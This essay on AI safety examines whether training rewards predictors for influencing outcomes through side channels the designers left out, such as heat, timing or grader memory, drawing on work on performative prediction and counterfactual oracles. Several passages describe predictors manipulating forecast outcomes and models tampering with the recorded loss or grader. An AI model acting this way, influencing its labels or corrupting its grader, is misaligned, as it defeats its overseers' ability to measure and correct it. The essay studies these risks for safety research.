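# When training can find side channels around a predictor's causal cut

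## Causal cuts and the channels they leave out

A predictor is a system trained to state what is or will be true, and scored on accuracy. Examples include weather models, credit-risk models, and language models in their first phase of training. AI safety researchers have long proposed predictors as an alternative to agents, which choose actions in order to reach goals, reasoning that a system that only answers questions has no reason to steer events. A known weakness of this proposal is that people act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome that later decides its score. Designers can respond with a causal cut, which means arranging training so that it does not reward the predictor for outcomes its own outputs bring about.

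A causal cut covers the paths from output to outcome that the designers thought of. A running computer also draws power, gives off heat, takes time and shares memory with other programs, and any of these may affect the outcome. Whether training would produce a model that exploits such a path depends heavily on the kind of training.

### How influence can raise accuracy

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by getting better at prediction, or by changing who its users are or what they like so that they are easier to predict.

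The expected squared error of a numerical forecast is the squared distance between the forecast and the true mean, plus the variance of the outcome. A poor predictor can reduce its error by moving its forecast towards the mean, but a predictor that already reports the mean can only do so by reducing the variance, which requires influencing the outcome. So where there is an incentive to influence the outcome, influence accounts for a larger share of the possible gains as the predictor gets better.

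A bank run shows the same thing for probabilities. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

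Three forecasts are accurate once published, because f(p) = p at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The quadratic scoring rule is a standard rule under which honest reporting maximises the expected score as long as the report cannot affect the outcome. Under this rule, an accurate forecast of 60 percent earns 0.52 on average, and an accurate forecast of either 10 or 90 percent earns 0.82. The forecaster therefore scores higher when depositors' behaviour is nearly certain, whether or not the bank survives. The highest expected score, about 0.89, goes to a forecast of 100 percent, which is slightly inaccurate because it causes a run with probability 94.6 percent.

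A predictor can influence the outcomes it predicts, and even become more accurate as a result, without training having favoured that influence. In the experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI used one fixed prediction policy while people interacted with it repeatedly. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because the participants adapted, although nobody had optimised the policy for that effect.

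### Three places to make the cut

A causal cut is a design step that keeps a predictor from getting credit for outcomes its outputs cause along named paths. Credit is the change an update rule makes to the predictor's parameters because of a particular effect those parameters had.

The most developed current proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions of the model should favour a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The paper calls such training consequence-invariant. The predictor may still have information about its influence. It can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not increase its training objective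 (*AI Safety*, 2026).

Designers can put the cut in the score, in the update or in the way they collect data.

**In the score.** *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent an agent's decision, its reward and parts of the world, with arrows from cause to effect. In the paper's simplest diagram, an action A has arrows to S, the part of the world the agent may freely work through, and to Z, the part the designers do not want it to use as a means. S and Z each have an arrow to the reward R. The agent can have an incentive to control Z only if a directed path runs from A through Z to R, so deleting the arrow from A to Z removes that incentive.

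The score then has to match the thinned-out diagram. For a single decision the two objectives are:

ordinary objective: U(a) = R(S(a), Z(a))

path-specific objective: U(a) = R(S(a), Z(ā))

Here S(a) is the value S takes when the agent does a, and Z(ā) is the value Z would have taken if the agent had done some default action ā instead. The general version adds later time steps and an assumed policy for the agent's future actions, but it makes the same substitution. The action has its effects through S, while Z takes the values it would have taken under the default action.

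In the newspaper case, A is the forecast, Z is the depositors' behaviour, and the default action is to publish nothing. The score compares the forecast with whether a bank run would have happened if nobody had read it. If the probability of that run is 20 percent, the best forecast is 20 percent, and frightening the depositors does not improve the score. But if the paper publishes that forecast, the formula above gives a true probability of 15.8 percent, so the forecast is accurate only for the case in which it is not published.

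Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective, which is computed as though the person were still on the path, takes the long one. But if one of its random moves puts the person in the river, it then takes the short path. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person, but the agent still responds to whether the path is clear.

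Computing Z(ā) is the hard part. The designers can simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how Z normally evolves, or freeze Z at its starting value. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify these quantities beyond effects within one time step, so someone has to supply a causal model and use it to calculate them.

**In the update.** Many training methods improve a model by following the gradient of its score, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the score fastest. A stop-gradient treats some quantity in that calculation as a constant, so the quantity keeps its value but its derivative becomes zero.

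For a probability forecast p with true probability f(p), the full derivative of the expected score has two parts:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p)

The function g depends on the scoring rule; for the quadratic rule it is 4p − 2. The left-hand part is the gain from moving the forecast closer to the truth, and the right-hand part is the gain from moving the truth. A stop-gradient on f(p) removes the right-hand part. Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that the remaining part is zero when the forecast is accurate. At 90 percent in the bank example, the removed part is about +1.02, which would favour still more alarming forecasts. With the stop-gradient in place, a forecast that moves in small enough steps settles at 90 percent if it starts above 60 and at 10 percent if it starts below 60.

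So the forecast still affects the bank, and the starting point determines whether the bank survives, but the predictor no longer optimises that effect. Treutlein and Hudson therefore rate such predictors as safer than ones that optimise their influence, but less safe than ones that predict only what they cannot influence.

Bengio and colleagues also use this device. They require that when simulated consequences of a released prediction are used to update the predictor, no signal flows back through that prediction. One of their constructions splits the objective into a part for explaining past data and a part for predicting the future, and puts a stop-gradient between them so that errors about the future cannot change the model's account of the past. They say they have not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

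The designers can also make the cut in data collection, by keeping the output from everyone until the label, the recorded outcome that training compares with the forecast, is fixed. The newspaper's AI writes its forecast, an editor locks it away, and nobody compares it with the outcome until the month has passed. Counterfactual oracles, which learn only from occasions when nobody reads their answer, build on this idea. Bengio and colleagues go further and fix the whole dataset before a training run begins. The consequences of deployed answers may enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary observations, but never the run that produced those answers.

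A path-specific score and a stop-gradient change how the predictor is scored or trained, but people can still read its forecast. Locking the forecast in a drawer prevents anyone from reading it, but doesn't block any effects of running the computer that produced it.

### Side channels

In computer security, a side channel is a way of learning a secret from a machine's physical behavior, such as the time it takes or the power it draws while encrypting a message. Here the term is broader and means any route by which a predictor's computation affects the world, or is affected by it, that the designers' causal model leaves out.

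Computation can influence its surroundings through side channels. It warms a room, loads a power supply, slows down other programs on the same machine, and leaves traces in shared memory. Side channels can also carry information into a program. A program that can time its own operations may infer from a slowdown that the processor is hot, and so get some information about the room's temperature without a temperature sensor. Another example of an inward channel is the evolved radio, a circuit that picked up a signal from nearby computers when its designers wanted it to generate one.

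*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the corresponding conditions for incentives. A decision-maker can have a control incentive on a variable only if a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to the payoff. They can have a response incentive only if the variable affects something they observe, and that observation adds information about a payoff the decision can affect. In the paper's example, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance and to respond to the number of graduate students in the class, though the lecturer can't change that number. The lecturer has neither incentive for student illness, because they can't cause it or know of it in time.

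The direction of a channel matters for safety. A predictor that reads its room through a timing channel may forecast better, which is odd and perhaps unwelcome, but it changes nothing outside. An outward channel can change the outcome. A model with both could in principle act like a thermostat, sensing the state of the room and adjusting its computation in response.

The incentive criteria above cannot detect a channel that is missing from the diagram. Suppose the world contains a path from A to R through heat, H, but the designers' diagram has only S and Z. They delete the arrow from A to Z and correctly prove that no control incentive on Z remains. The proof doesn't cover H, because H isn't in the diagram. With the same diagram and proof, whether heat can affect the score depends on how the designers compute it. If they compute all of it in a simulator built from the diagram, heat cannot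 affect it. If they take readings from the real room and correct them only for Z, the effect of heat stays in the score, mixed in with the effect of the weather.

Farquhar and colleagues list discovering the causal graph among their method's limitations, since it is unclear which variables to include in real settings. Cuts placed elsewhere can also miss channels. A stop-gradient acts only on quantities inside the training program, so it doesn't block effects that travel through the air of a machine room. Locking the forecast away prevents it from having effects through its readers, but the heat from computing it has already escaped by then.

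The formal part of the Scientist AI proposal has the same boundary. Bengio and colleagues define the deployed predictor as the numbers it releases, or its refusals to release one, and admit only causal models in which those numbers are not causes of the training data. This condition does not cover heat given off while computing the numbers. They do close one physical route by requiring the predictor to keep no writable memory between queries. Their fixed dataset may well close the heat route too, but that protection would come from settling the labels before the computer starts, not from the causal diagram.

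### A machine room

In an invented example for comparing training methods, a model forecasts what the temperature will be in one hour in the room that houses its computer. Operators who read the forecast might adjust the cooling and so help make the forecast true or false. The designers cut that path by sealing each forecast until the thermometer reading has been recorded.

The model's parameters also determine how much computation it does before it answers. Call the amount k, on a scale from 0 to 1. More computation means more heat. In this room it also means steadier cooling: with little heat to remove, the cooling unit switches on and off and the temperature swings, whereas under a constant load it runs evenly. The unit carries off the extra heat, so the mean temperature stays at 20 degrees whatever k is. The variance falls from 4 to 1:

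variance = 4 − 3k

The forecast is always 20 degrees, the correct mean, so its expected squared error equals the variance, which is 4 at k = 0, 2.5 at k = 0.5, and 1 at k = 1. An auditor who compares forecasts sees no difference between settings. The entire reduction in error comes from a quantity that appears in no output, along a path missing from the designers' diagram.

The closest published example is a test problem by Krueger and colleagues. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its variance at the next step. The learner has this effect through the prediction itself, which immediately adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the number it misstates. The predictor in the machine room instead affects the outcome through its computation, and its forecast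 stays correct.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between present and revealed incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learning algorithm would tend to find that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. In the machine room, the incentive to raise k is present by construction, but whether it is revealed depends on how the model learns.

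## The feedback condition, premise by premise

In the machine room, a model that computes more makes the temperature steadier and so scores better. This is true under every training method, but only some methods would train the model to exploit it. The feedback condition is the claim that training optimises the use of a side channel only if the effects of that use return to the training signal and the update rule credits the parameters for them. The training signal is everything that determines which parameters are kept, including losses, rewards, labels and an engineer's choice between two saved versions of a model.

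The condition breaks down into four requirements:

1. Variation: the models that training could produce differ in how they use the channel.
2. Effect: this difference in use changes something in the world.
3. Return: the change in the world alters the training signal.
4. Credit: the update rule makes parameters more likely to survive when their effect improved the score, and less likely when it worsened the score.

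A training process can meet all four premises and still not produce a model that exploits the channel. For instance, if a constant load made the cooling unit less steady, training would favour low values of k. The effect might also be too weak to show through the noise, or the model too small to learn the behaviour.

### Removing one requirement at a time

Suppose the program performs a fixed amount of computation, so that every candidate model runs at k = 0.5. The heat steadies the room and lowers the variance from 4 to 2.5, but it does so equally for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one training selects.

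The candidates must behave differently during training. In the discussion of his post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) compares a predictor that tries to bring its output close to the label with one that tries to lower the number the grading system records. As long as neither interferes with the grading, they behave identically, so training cannot separate them by score.

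Now suppose k differs between models, but the chip fills its idle cycles with dummy operations and so always draws full power. The models do different amounts of useful computation, but they all give off the same heat, so the variation in k has no effect on it.

Moving the thermometer to a building across town removes only the return. The machine room's temperature still becomes steadier as k rises, but the readings used as labels have a variance of 4 whatever the model does, so no loss, reward or choice between models depends on k.

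Credit fails when gradient descent trains the model in the original machine room. A higher k still makes the readings steadier. But once a reading is fixed, changing k does not change the forecast's distance from it, so the gradient with respect to k is zero on every reading.

*Partial Agency* describes a similar failure in a network whose answer to one question can make a later question easier. The gain on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that answer it, but not specifically the parts that made it easier. If those parts reduce accuracy on the earlier question, the gradient from that question weakens them. If the same parts happen to do both jobs, the later gain would reinforce the manipulation. The essay considers this fragile because the gain also strengthens any other parts that can answer the later question, and these don't reduce accuracy on the earlier one.

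### The two terms of the derivative

When a model influences its own data, its parameters enter the loss in two places. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give each place its own symbol:

L(θ₁, θ₂) = average loss of model θ₁ on the data that arise while model θ₂ is running

The loss that a running model actually incurs is L(θ, θ). Write ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on one data point z, and p(z; θ) for the probability density of z while that model runs. Then:

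L(θ, θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz

Because θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms, as in the derivation in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021):

dL/dθ = ∫ (∂ℓ/∂θ) p dz + ∫ ℓ (∂p/∂θ) dz

The left-hand integral is the direct term, which measures how the loss would change if the model changed while the data stayed fixed. The right-hand integral is the term through the data, which measures how the loss would change if the data shifted while the model's answers stayed fixed.

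To apply this to the machine room, let the model learn its forecast, m, as well as k. If m′ and k′ are the settings of the model that is running when the thermometer takes its reading, then:

L((m, k), (m′, k′)) = (m − 20)² + 4 − 3k′

| Parameter | Direct term | Term through the data | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, the forecast | 2(m − 20) | 0 | 2(m − 20) |
| k, the amount of computation | 0 | −3 | −3 |

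A model that starts at m = 22 and k = 0 has an expected loss of 8. If it follows the direct term, m moves to 20, k stays at 0, and the loss settles at 4. If it follows the total derivative, k rises as well, and the loss falls to 1.

The two derivatives can also have opposite signs. Suppose the designers penalize electricity use by adding k to the loss. The direct derivative with respect to k becomes +1 and the total derivative becomes −2. Training on the direct term now pushes k down to 0, where the loss is 4, although k = 1 would give a loss of 2. The small direct penalty eliminates use of the channel even though the channel's benefit is three times as large.

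Ordinary training follows the direct term because of how it computes gradients. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for neural networks, applies the chain rule backwards through the operations that led from the parameters to the loss. It treats a thermometer reading as a fixed number, because k affects the reading through a processor, a room and a cooling unit, none of which is an operation in the training program. Averaging the gradients over many readings therefore estimates the direct term alone. Treutlein and Hudson make the same distinction by noting that averaging the gradients of individual scores leaves out the predictor's influence on outcomes, whereas taking the gradient of the average score includes it.

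*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday case in which leaving out the influence is a mistake. A seller sets a profit margin and wants to maximise profit, which is the margin times the number of sales. The direct term treats sales as fixed, so at 100 sales a day it implies that raising the margin by one dollar adds 100 dollars a day, whatever the current margin. A seller who followed only the direct term would therefore always raise the price.

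The literature on performative prediction, which studies models that change their own data, distinguishes two points where training can end up. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines parameters as performatively stable if they minimise the loss on the data they induce, with those data held fixed. They are performatively optimal if no other parameters give a lower loss when each set is evaluated on the data it induces. In the machine room without the electricity charge, every value of k is stable as long as the forecast is 20 degrees, but only k = 1 is optimal. Training on the direct term therefore leaves k where it started, apart from any drift caused by noise in the updates.

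Stable and optimal points usually differ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the function linking forecasts to outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely inaccurate, except possibly when it is completely certain.

An example from Izzo and colleagues shows how far the point where training settles can be from the point of lowest loss, and why the credit requirement has to specify a direction. The loss is θz, and the average value of z is a₁θ + a₀. With a₁ = 2 and a₀ = 1, the expected loss is 2θ² + θ, which has its minimum of −1/8 at θ = −1/4. Repeated gradient descent, which collects new data at each step and then treats them as fixed, can only settle where the average of z is zero, at θ = −1/2, where the loss is 0. Refitting the model completely at each step, with θ confined between −1 and 1, is worse still, because θ jumps back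 and forth between the two ends.

In this example, the parameters change the data and the changed data alter the next update, so there is return. But training can respond to a model's consequences without optimising them, and here neither procedure favours values of θ for improving the score through their effect on the data.

### Recovering the missing term

The direct term is easy to obtain because the label shows the right answer. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learning systems turn feedback into improvements, says prediction gets its gradients "for free" because, whatever the model predicted, moving the prediction towards what happened would have been better. When a system is learning to act, the feedback shows what followed from the action taken but not what would have followed from another. The term through the data is hard to estimate for the same reason, since it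 depends on how the readings would have differed with different parameters.

One way to find out how a model's parameters affect the data is to change them deliberately and compare the results, as Hamaguchi and colleagues do. At each step, their basic algorithm deploys the current model, then two more versions for each parameter, one with it raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. A model with n parameters therefore needs 2n extra deployments per update, or two billion for a network with a billion parameters. Hamaguchi and colleagues also offer a variant that needs fewer samples. Izzo and colleagues instead reuse data from earlier deployments, but they need at least as many of those deployments as the model has parameters.

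In the machine room, two deployments are enough to calculate the missing term. The variance is 2.8 at k = 0.4 and 2.2 at k = 0.6. Dividing the difference of −0.6 by the change of 0.2 in k gives −3, which is the entire missing term. The calculation doesn't require knowing that heat is involved. Both published methods assume some statistical form for the data, but neither requires a description of how the parameters affect the data. The estimate includes every path from the parameters to the readings, including any missing from the designers' causal diagram.

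Credit can also reach k without anyone estimating a derivative. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes an old division among researchers working on classifier systems, programs built from many small rules. One school passed credit to individual rules, which gained influence when they contributed to a good result. The other evolved complete sets of rules and selected them by overall performance. Under the second approach, a useful rule spreads because the set containing it does well, even if nobody can tell which rule was responsible. An engineer who runs two predictors in the machine room for a month each and keeps the one with the lower error gives k credit in the same way.

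### Effects, incentives and selection

Discussions of predictors often conflate three claims: that a channel has effects, that an objective contains an incentive to use the channel, and that training selects for using it. There are several ways for one of these claims to be true while another is false.

A channel can have effects that the objective gives no incentive to produce. The cooling unit in the machine room blows its exhaust into a corridor, and a higher k makes the corridor warmer. People walking through may care, but the score doesn't depend on the corridor's temperature.

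An incentive can exist without selection. Carey and colleagues say that a decision-maker has a control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation in which a different decision would change the expected payoff through its effect on that variable alone. In the machine room, the optimal setting is k = 1, which gives a variance of 1. If the variance took the value that k = 0 would produce, the expected loss would rise to 4, so there is a control incentive on the variance. This calculation doesn't involve a training method. Carey and colleagues say that analysing incentives lets one predict behaviour by assuming that the decision-maker is capable enough to do what serves its goal. Backpropagation on fixed readings gives no reason to expect that k will reach its optimal setting.

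Their definition also excludes benefits that the system cannot bring about. Under an earlier definition, a chess program would have a related kind of incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

The test set is a familiar case of an incentive without selection. Krueger and colleagues point out that a model would score better if it fitted the test set, the data used to measure a finished model, and that engineers deal with this by keeping that data out of training. The incentive remains, but training cannot act on it.

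Even an incentive that is revealed, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, may not show up in a trained model, because the model may be too small, have seen too little data, or miss the incentive by chance. A training method may therefore respond to the channel even if a model it produces leaves k low. Krueger and colleagues kept their test problems very simple so that they could be confident a learner would pursue any revealed incentive. Hiding an incentive from a learner does not rule out the behaviour either, since it may still arise as a by-product of something else.

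### Scores from a model and scores from the world

A simulator that leaves out heat removes the return for every update rule. If the simulated temperature always has a variance of 4, candidates that differ only in k have the same expected score. The total derivative with respect to k is therefore zero, and gradient descent, nudging the parameters and comparing whole models all give k no credit.

If the labels come from the real thermometer, the derivative of −3 exists, and only the choice of update rule keeps training from following it. This protection is weaker because an engineer can remove it without changing the predictor or its loss, by adding an automatic search over learning rates or by keeping the best of several models. Krueger and colleagues warn that such changes can seem harmless but still lead a learner to act on incentives that had stayed hidden during its earlier training.

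A simulator also protects only as long as its contents do not depend on the model being trained. If the designers recalibrate it each month using readings from the real room, its variance will follow the room's, and the channel will return with a delay. Running the model at k = 1 for one month would then make the simulated temperature easier to predict the next month.

Alex Turner raises a more basic objection in the discussion under Wei Dai's post. Wei Dai had argued that a predictor could not cheat its score if only a secure automatic system received its output during training and measured the distance between output and label. Turner replies that the grading system is itself a physical object that the predictor's computation can affect. A simulated thermometer also runs on a computer, and a program that could disturb that computer's memory would have a channel to its score outside the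 simulated room.

Wei Dai accepts that this might be possible but asks whether the risk isn't much smaller than in a system that generates its labels after someone has seen the output. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies instead that gradient descent would not optimise for tampering with the grading. A model that gave itself zero loss by tampering would stop being updated, as would one that interfered with training by other means, but he groups this with the problem of what goals a trained model has internally.

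Christiano's reply distinguishes starting to tamper from continuing to tamper. Gradient descent may have no tendency to move a model towards tampering, yet may leave a model unchanged once it has begun to tamper. Whether this persistence amounts to selection depends on what training does to models that do not tamper.

### A learning rule that resets failures

In the same discussion, a participant named Ofer describes a learning rule that selects models only by leaving them unchanged. Training consists of episodes, each with a goal. If the model fails, the rule replaces all its parameters with random ones, and if it succeeds, the rule leaves them alone. Each decision depends only on whether the model succeeded in the episode that just ended. But Ofer argues that if training runs long enough, it should end with a model whose behaviour leads to success in every future episode, provided such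 a model exists.

A variant of the machine room shows how this happens. Suppose the heat takes one episode to affect the temperature. If the computer works hard during one episode, the temperature in the next is so steady that any model's forecast succeeds, but if the computer is idle, a forecast succeeds half the time. One random model in a hundred makes the computer work hard, and the rest leave it idle.

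An idle model survives each episode with probability one half, so the rule replaces it after two episodes on average. A hard-working model that follows an idle one has the same chance of failing in its first episode, because its heat hasn't had time to take effect. If it survives that episode, the heat from each episode ensures success in the next, so the rule never replaces it. Starting from an idle room, training reaches such a model after about 200 random draws, or roughly 400 episodes.

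The objective for a single episode gives no incentive to work hard, because the heat arrives too late to affect that episode's forecast. Training still selects for working hard, so reading the objective alone would not reveal which behaviour the designers' update rule favours.

All four requirements hold in this case. Random models vary in how much computation they do, their heat affects the room, and the room affects the next success or failure. Ofer's rule never strengthens anything, but it credits the model that computes more by keeping its parameters and erasing those of the others. So the credit requirement has to count keeping parameters as well as changing them. If it counted only gradients that flow back from the effect, the rule would be a counterexample to the feedback condition.

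Wei Dai answers that online gradient descent, which updates a model after each new example, does not seem to behave this way. If some parameters increase the loss in the current episode and reduce it in later ones, the gradient from the current episode moves the model away from them. Ofer agrees, and in November 2019 he added a note that his argument no longer seemed to apply to common practical learning algorithms.

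Wei Dai's answer relies on the behaviour being penalised in the current episode. The electricity charge makes gradient descent push k down. Without that charge, the direct derivative is zero, so gradient descent neither encourages nor discourages the extra computation.

### Testing an algorithm for selection

Wei Dai then asks how anyone could recognise an algorithm like Ofer's without running it or simulating it mentally. Christiano says he uses the term episodic algorithm for one that actually optimises performance within an episode. He says Ofer's rule does not qualify because it optimises total performance and essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes. Wei Dai finds this hard to see from the rule itself, which appears to consider only the current episode.

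Ofer suggests looking at which parameter values persist through training. If a value is more likely to last into the final model when it causes behaviour that benefits future episodes, the learning algorithm may be more likely to produce models that act for the sake of later episodes. His reset rule clearly has this property. Gradient descent on fixed labels does not have it for k in the machine room, where the direct update to k is zero whether or not the room becomes steadier.

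As Ofer words it, the criterion covers only benefits to future episodes. In the original machine room, the heat a model gives off before answering affects the temperature one hour later, which determines the score for that same answer. To cover this case, the criterion has to be whether a parameter's value is more likely to persist because of any score improvement through the channel, in the current episode or a future one.

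Christiano proposes a more general test, which is to choose a property P and check whether the algorithm would be more likely to produce a policy that has it. If P is taking actions that lead to high rewards in future episodes, the answer for Ofer's rule is yes, because any policy that lasts a long time must have that property. Christiano sees no obvious mechanism that would favour P in normal reinforcement learning algorithms.

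To test for selection through a side channel, we have to compare how often training produces models with property P when the channel works and when it is blocked. If training selects for using the channel, such models should be more common when it works. The comparison is needed because computing more might also improve the forecast in the ordinary way. Suppose this adds (1 − k)² to the loss. The direct derivative is then −2(1 − k), and gradient descent raises k to 1. If P is running at high k, the answer to Christiano's question is yes. But gradient descent would have raised k just as far with the thermometer across town, so the heat made no difference.

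Even a difference between the two runs shows only that the channel affected training, not that training optimised its use. In Izzo and colleagues' example, θ's influence on the data changes where training settles, although no update favours θ for that influence. To show optimisation, one also needs to know that the difference is towards a better score and that the update rule produced it for that reason.

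Christiano concedes that a mechanism could exist even if none is obvious. Ruling one out would take a proof that the algorithm converges to optimising the reward in each episode. He sees no mechanical way to test for this, or for almost any other property that comes up in such arguments. Asked whether such proofs exist, he says that most algorithms in use at the time were known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising per-episode rewards.

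Such a proof would answer Ofer's worry about influence from one episode on the next, but it would not settle the original machine room case, where the influence stays within one episode. An algorithm that converged to the best possible score in each episode would raise k to 1.

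## Offline supervised training

Suppose the designers of the machine room stop training on live readings. They take last year's thermometer log, 8,760 hourly readings with a variance of 4, and fit the model to it over a weekend. The computer still gives off heat while it trains, and a higher k still steadies the room that weekend, but last year's readings stay as they were. For every value of k, the expected loss is now:

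(m − 20)² + 4

With the archive, the density of the data no longer depends on the model, so the term through the data in the previous section's product rule is zero. Backpropagation therefore misses nothing, whereas with live readings it left out a term of −3. An engineer who nudged k and compared the results, or trained a hundred models and kept the best, would also find no benefit in a higher k.

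The log may contain the effects of earlier computation. If another program put load on the computer last year, for example, the readings might have a variance of 2.5. But every candidate model is scored on the same readings, so none can improve its score by changing them.

The labels exist before the run starts, so nothing the model does during the run can have caused them. This argument needs no causal diagram, and it covers channels nobody has thought of. It assumes that nobody adds or revises labels during the run, that every choice between models uses only those labels, and that the machine computes the losses correctly.

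### Counterfactual oracles

A model fitted to last year's log gets no correction when the room changes. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, is designed to learn from new outcomes without being rewarded for influencing them through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a question-answering system. They assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release.

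With some small probability, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle its reward. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is:

R = I · S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, and S is a proper scoring rule, which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads o in an erasure event, so o cannot change F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

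Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erasure events, when nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from erasure events, and its error went to zero in those events but not on public forecasts, where profits exceeded the forecasts by 30 percent. If the network had learned from public outcomes instead, its forecast for this company could have settled at 10.5, where forecast and profit agree.

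The scheme limits what people can ask. To find out whether a medical treatment works, someone has to give the treatment during erasure events too. The scheme also rules out putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The sealed forecasts in the machine room work like erasures, so the reading still depends on k. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that maximises its expected reward. If the score is −(F − o)², such an oracle would answer 20 and run at k = 1.

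A side channel also makes the choice of scoring rule matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that, for an outcome F and a forecast o, the rules −(F − o)² and 2oF − o² have the same best answer, because they differ only by F², which the oracle cannot influence. A side channel could let the oracle influence F². It would then score better under −(F − o)² if the room's temperature were steadier. The expected score under 2oF − o² does not depend on the variance, but for an accurate forecast it equals the square of the mean temperature, which is 400 at 20 degrees and 441 at 21. If heat raised the mean, this rule would reward a warmer room.

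Later versions move the erasure out of the real world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with two linked diagrams, one for the actual world and one for a world in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasure events happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. As with the simulated thermometer, heat can affect such a score only if the designers' model includes it.

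Wei Dai's 2019 post restates the counterfactual oracle as an ordinary machine-learning procedure with three characteristics: people or systems produce the labels without causal influence from the oracle, the oracle keeps learning while it is in use, and episodes are selected for training at random. An erasure means that the current episode has been selected, which happens after the model has answered. As Paul Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, a model that cannot predict the selection cannot tell training cases from the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases should carry over. Labelling only a small random fraction of episodes also saves work when people label by hand.

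Wei Dai makes the labels independent of the oracle's output by isolating that output until the loss is computed, though people may look at the question in the meantime. Heat from the computation still escapes before the outcome occurs. This is hard to avoid for any forecaster that learns from the future, because it has to finish computing before the outcome. When the training data comes from an archive, the outcome occurs before the computation.

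The order also matters for another risk on Wei Dai's list. An oracle might predict that a hostile agent will one day control its labels, and give answers that suit that agent. If the labels are already in a secure archive, nobody can gain control of them later.

### The grader is a physical object

Alex Turner objects that a model's computation can affect the system that grades it. This objection also applies to archived labels, because the labels and the recorded loss are both stored in a computer's memory. Turner compares making the grader hard to hack with confining a dangerous system in a box, because in both cases the designers are still running something that looks for ways to harm them.

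Christiano's reply was that gradient descent does not optimise for tampering. Suppose some patterns of memory access disturb the stored loss, and let t, from 0 to 1, be how strongly a model produces them. The machine should record a loss of 4 for an accurate model, but it records 4 − 3t. Backpropagation differentiates the formula in the program, which does not contain t, so the gradient with respect to t is zero. But an engineer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the lowest recorded loss will tend to pick one with a high t, even though every label is a year old and no model has been deployed.

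So Christiano's reply applies to the gradient steps but not to the choice among finished models. A simple precaution is to save each model's answers and compare them with the labels on a machine that has never run any of the models.

Computation can affect an offline run in more ordinary ways. If each candidate trains for 24 hours, a model that does less computation per example gets through more examples and may finish with a lower loss, so its speed can affect whether it is selected. This effect stays within the training machine, but the designers' causal model may well omit it.

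Christiano also conceded that a model which gave itself zero loss would stop changing. This matters more when the labels are noisy. Stochastic gradient descent updates the model on a few examples at a time, so even a model that correctly forecasts 20 changes slightly after each reading that differs from 20. A model that overwrote every stored label with its own answer would not change at all. In an endless run with steps of constant size, the parameters could drift into such a state and stay there, much as Ofer's reset rule ends with a model that never fails. But nothing would steer them there, so they would have to reach a working exploit by chance. Real runs are finite and usually take smaller steps towards the end, so this seems unlikely.

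Christiano assigns the remaining problem to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model's own goals to match the objective it was trained on. Wei Dai first concluded that the designers need a model whose goal is to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, rather than the number the grader records. He then noticed that such a model could also reduce the true distance by changing the label. The designers therefore seem to need a model that minimises the distance while treating the label as beyond its influence, even where it isn't. Wei Dai calls this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and asks whether designers can get training to produce it.

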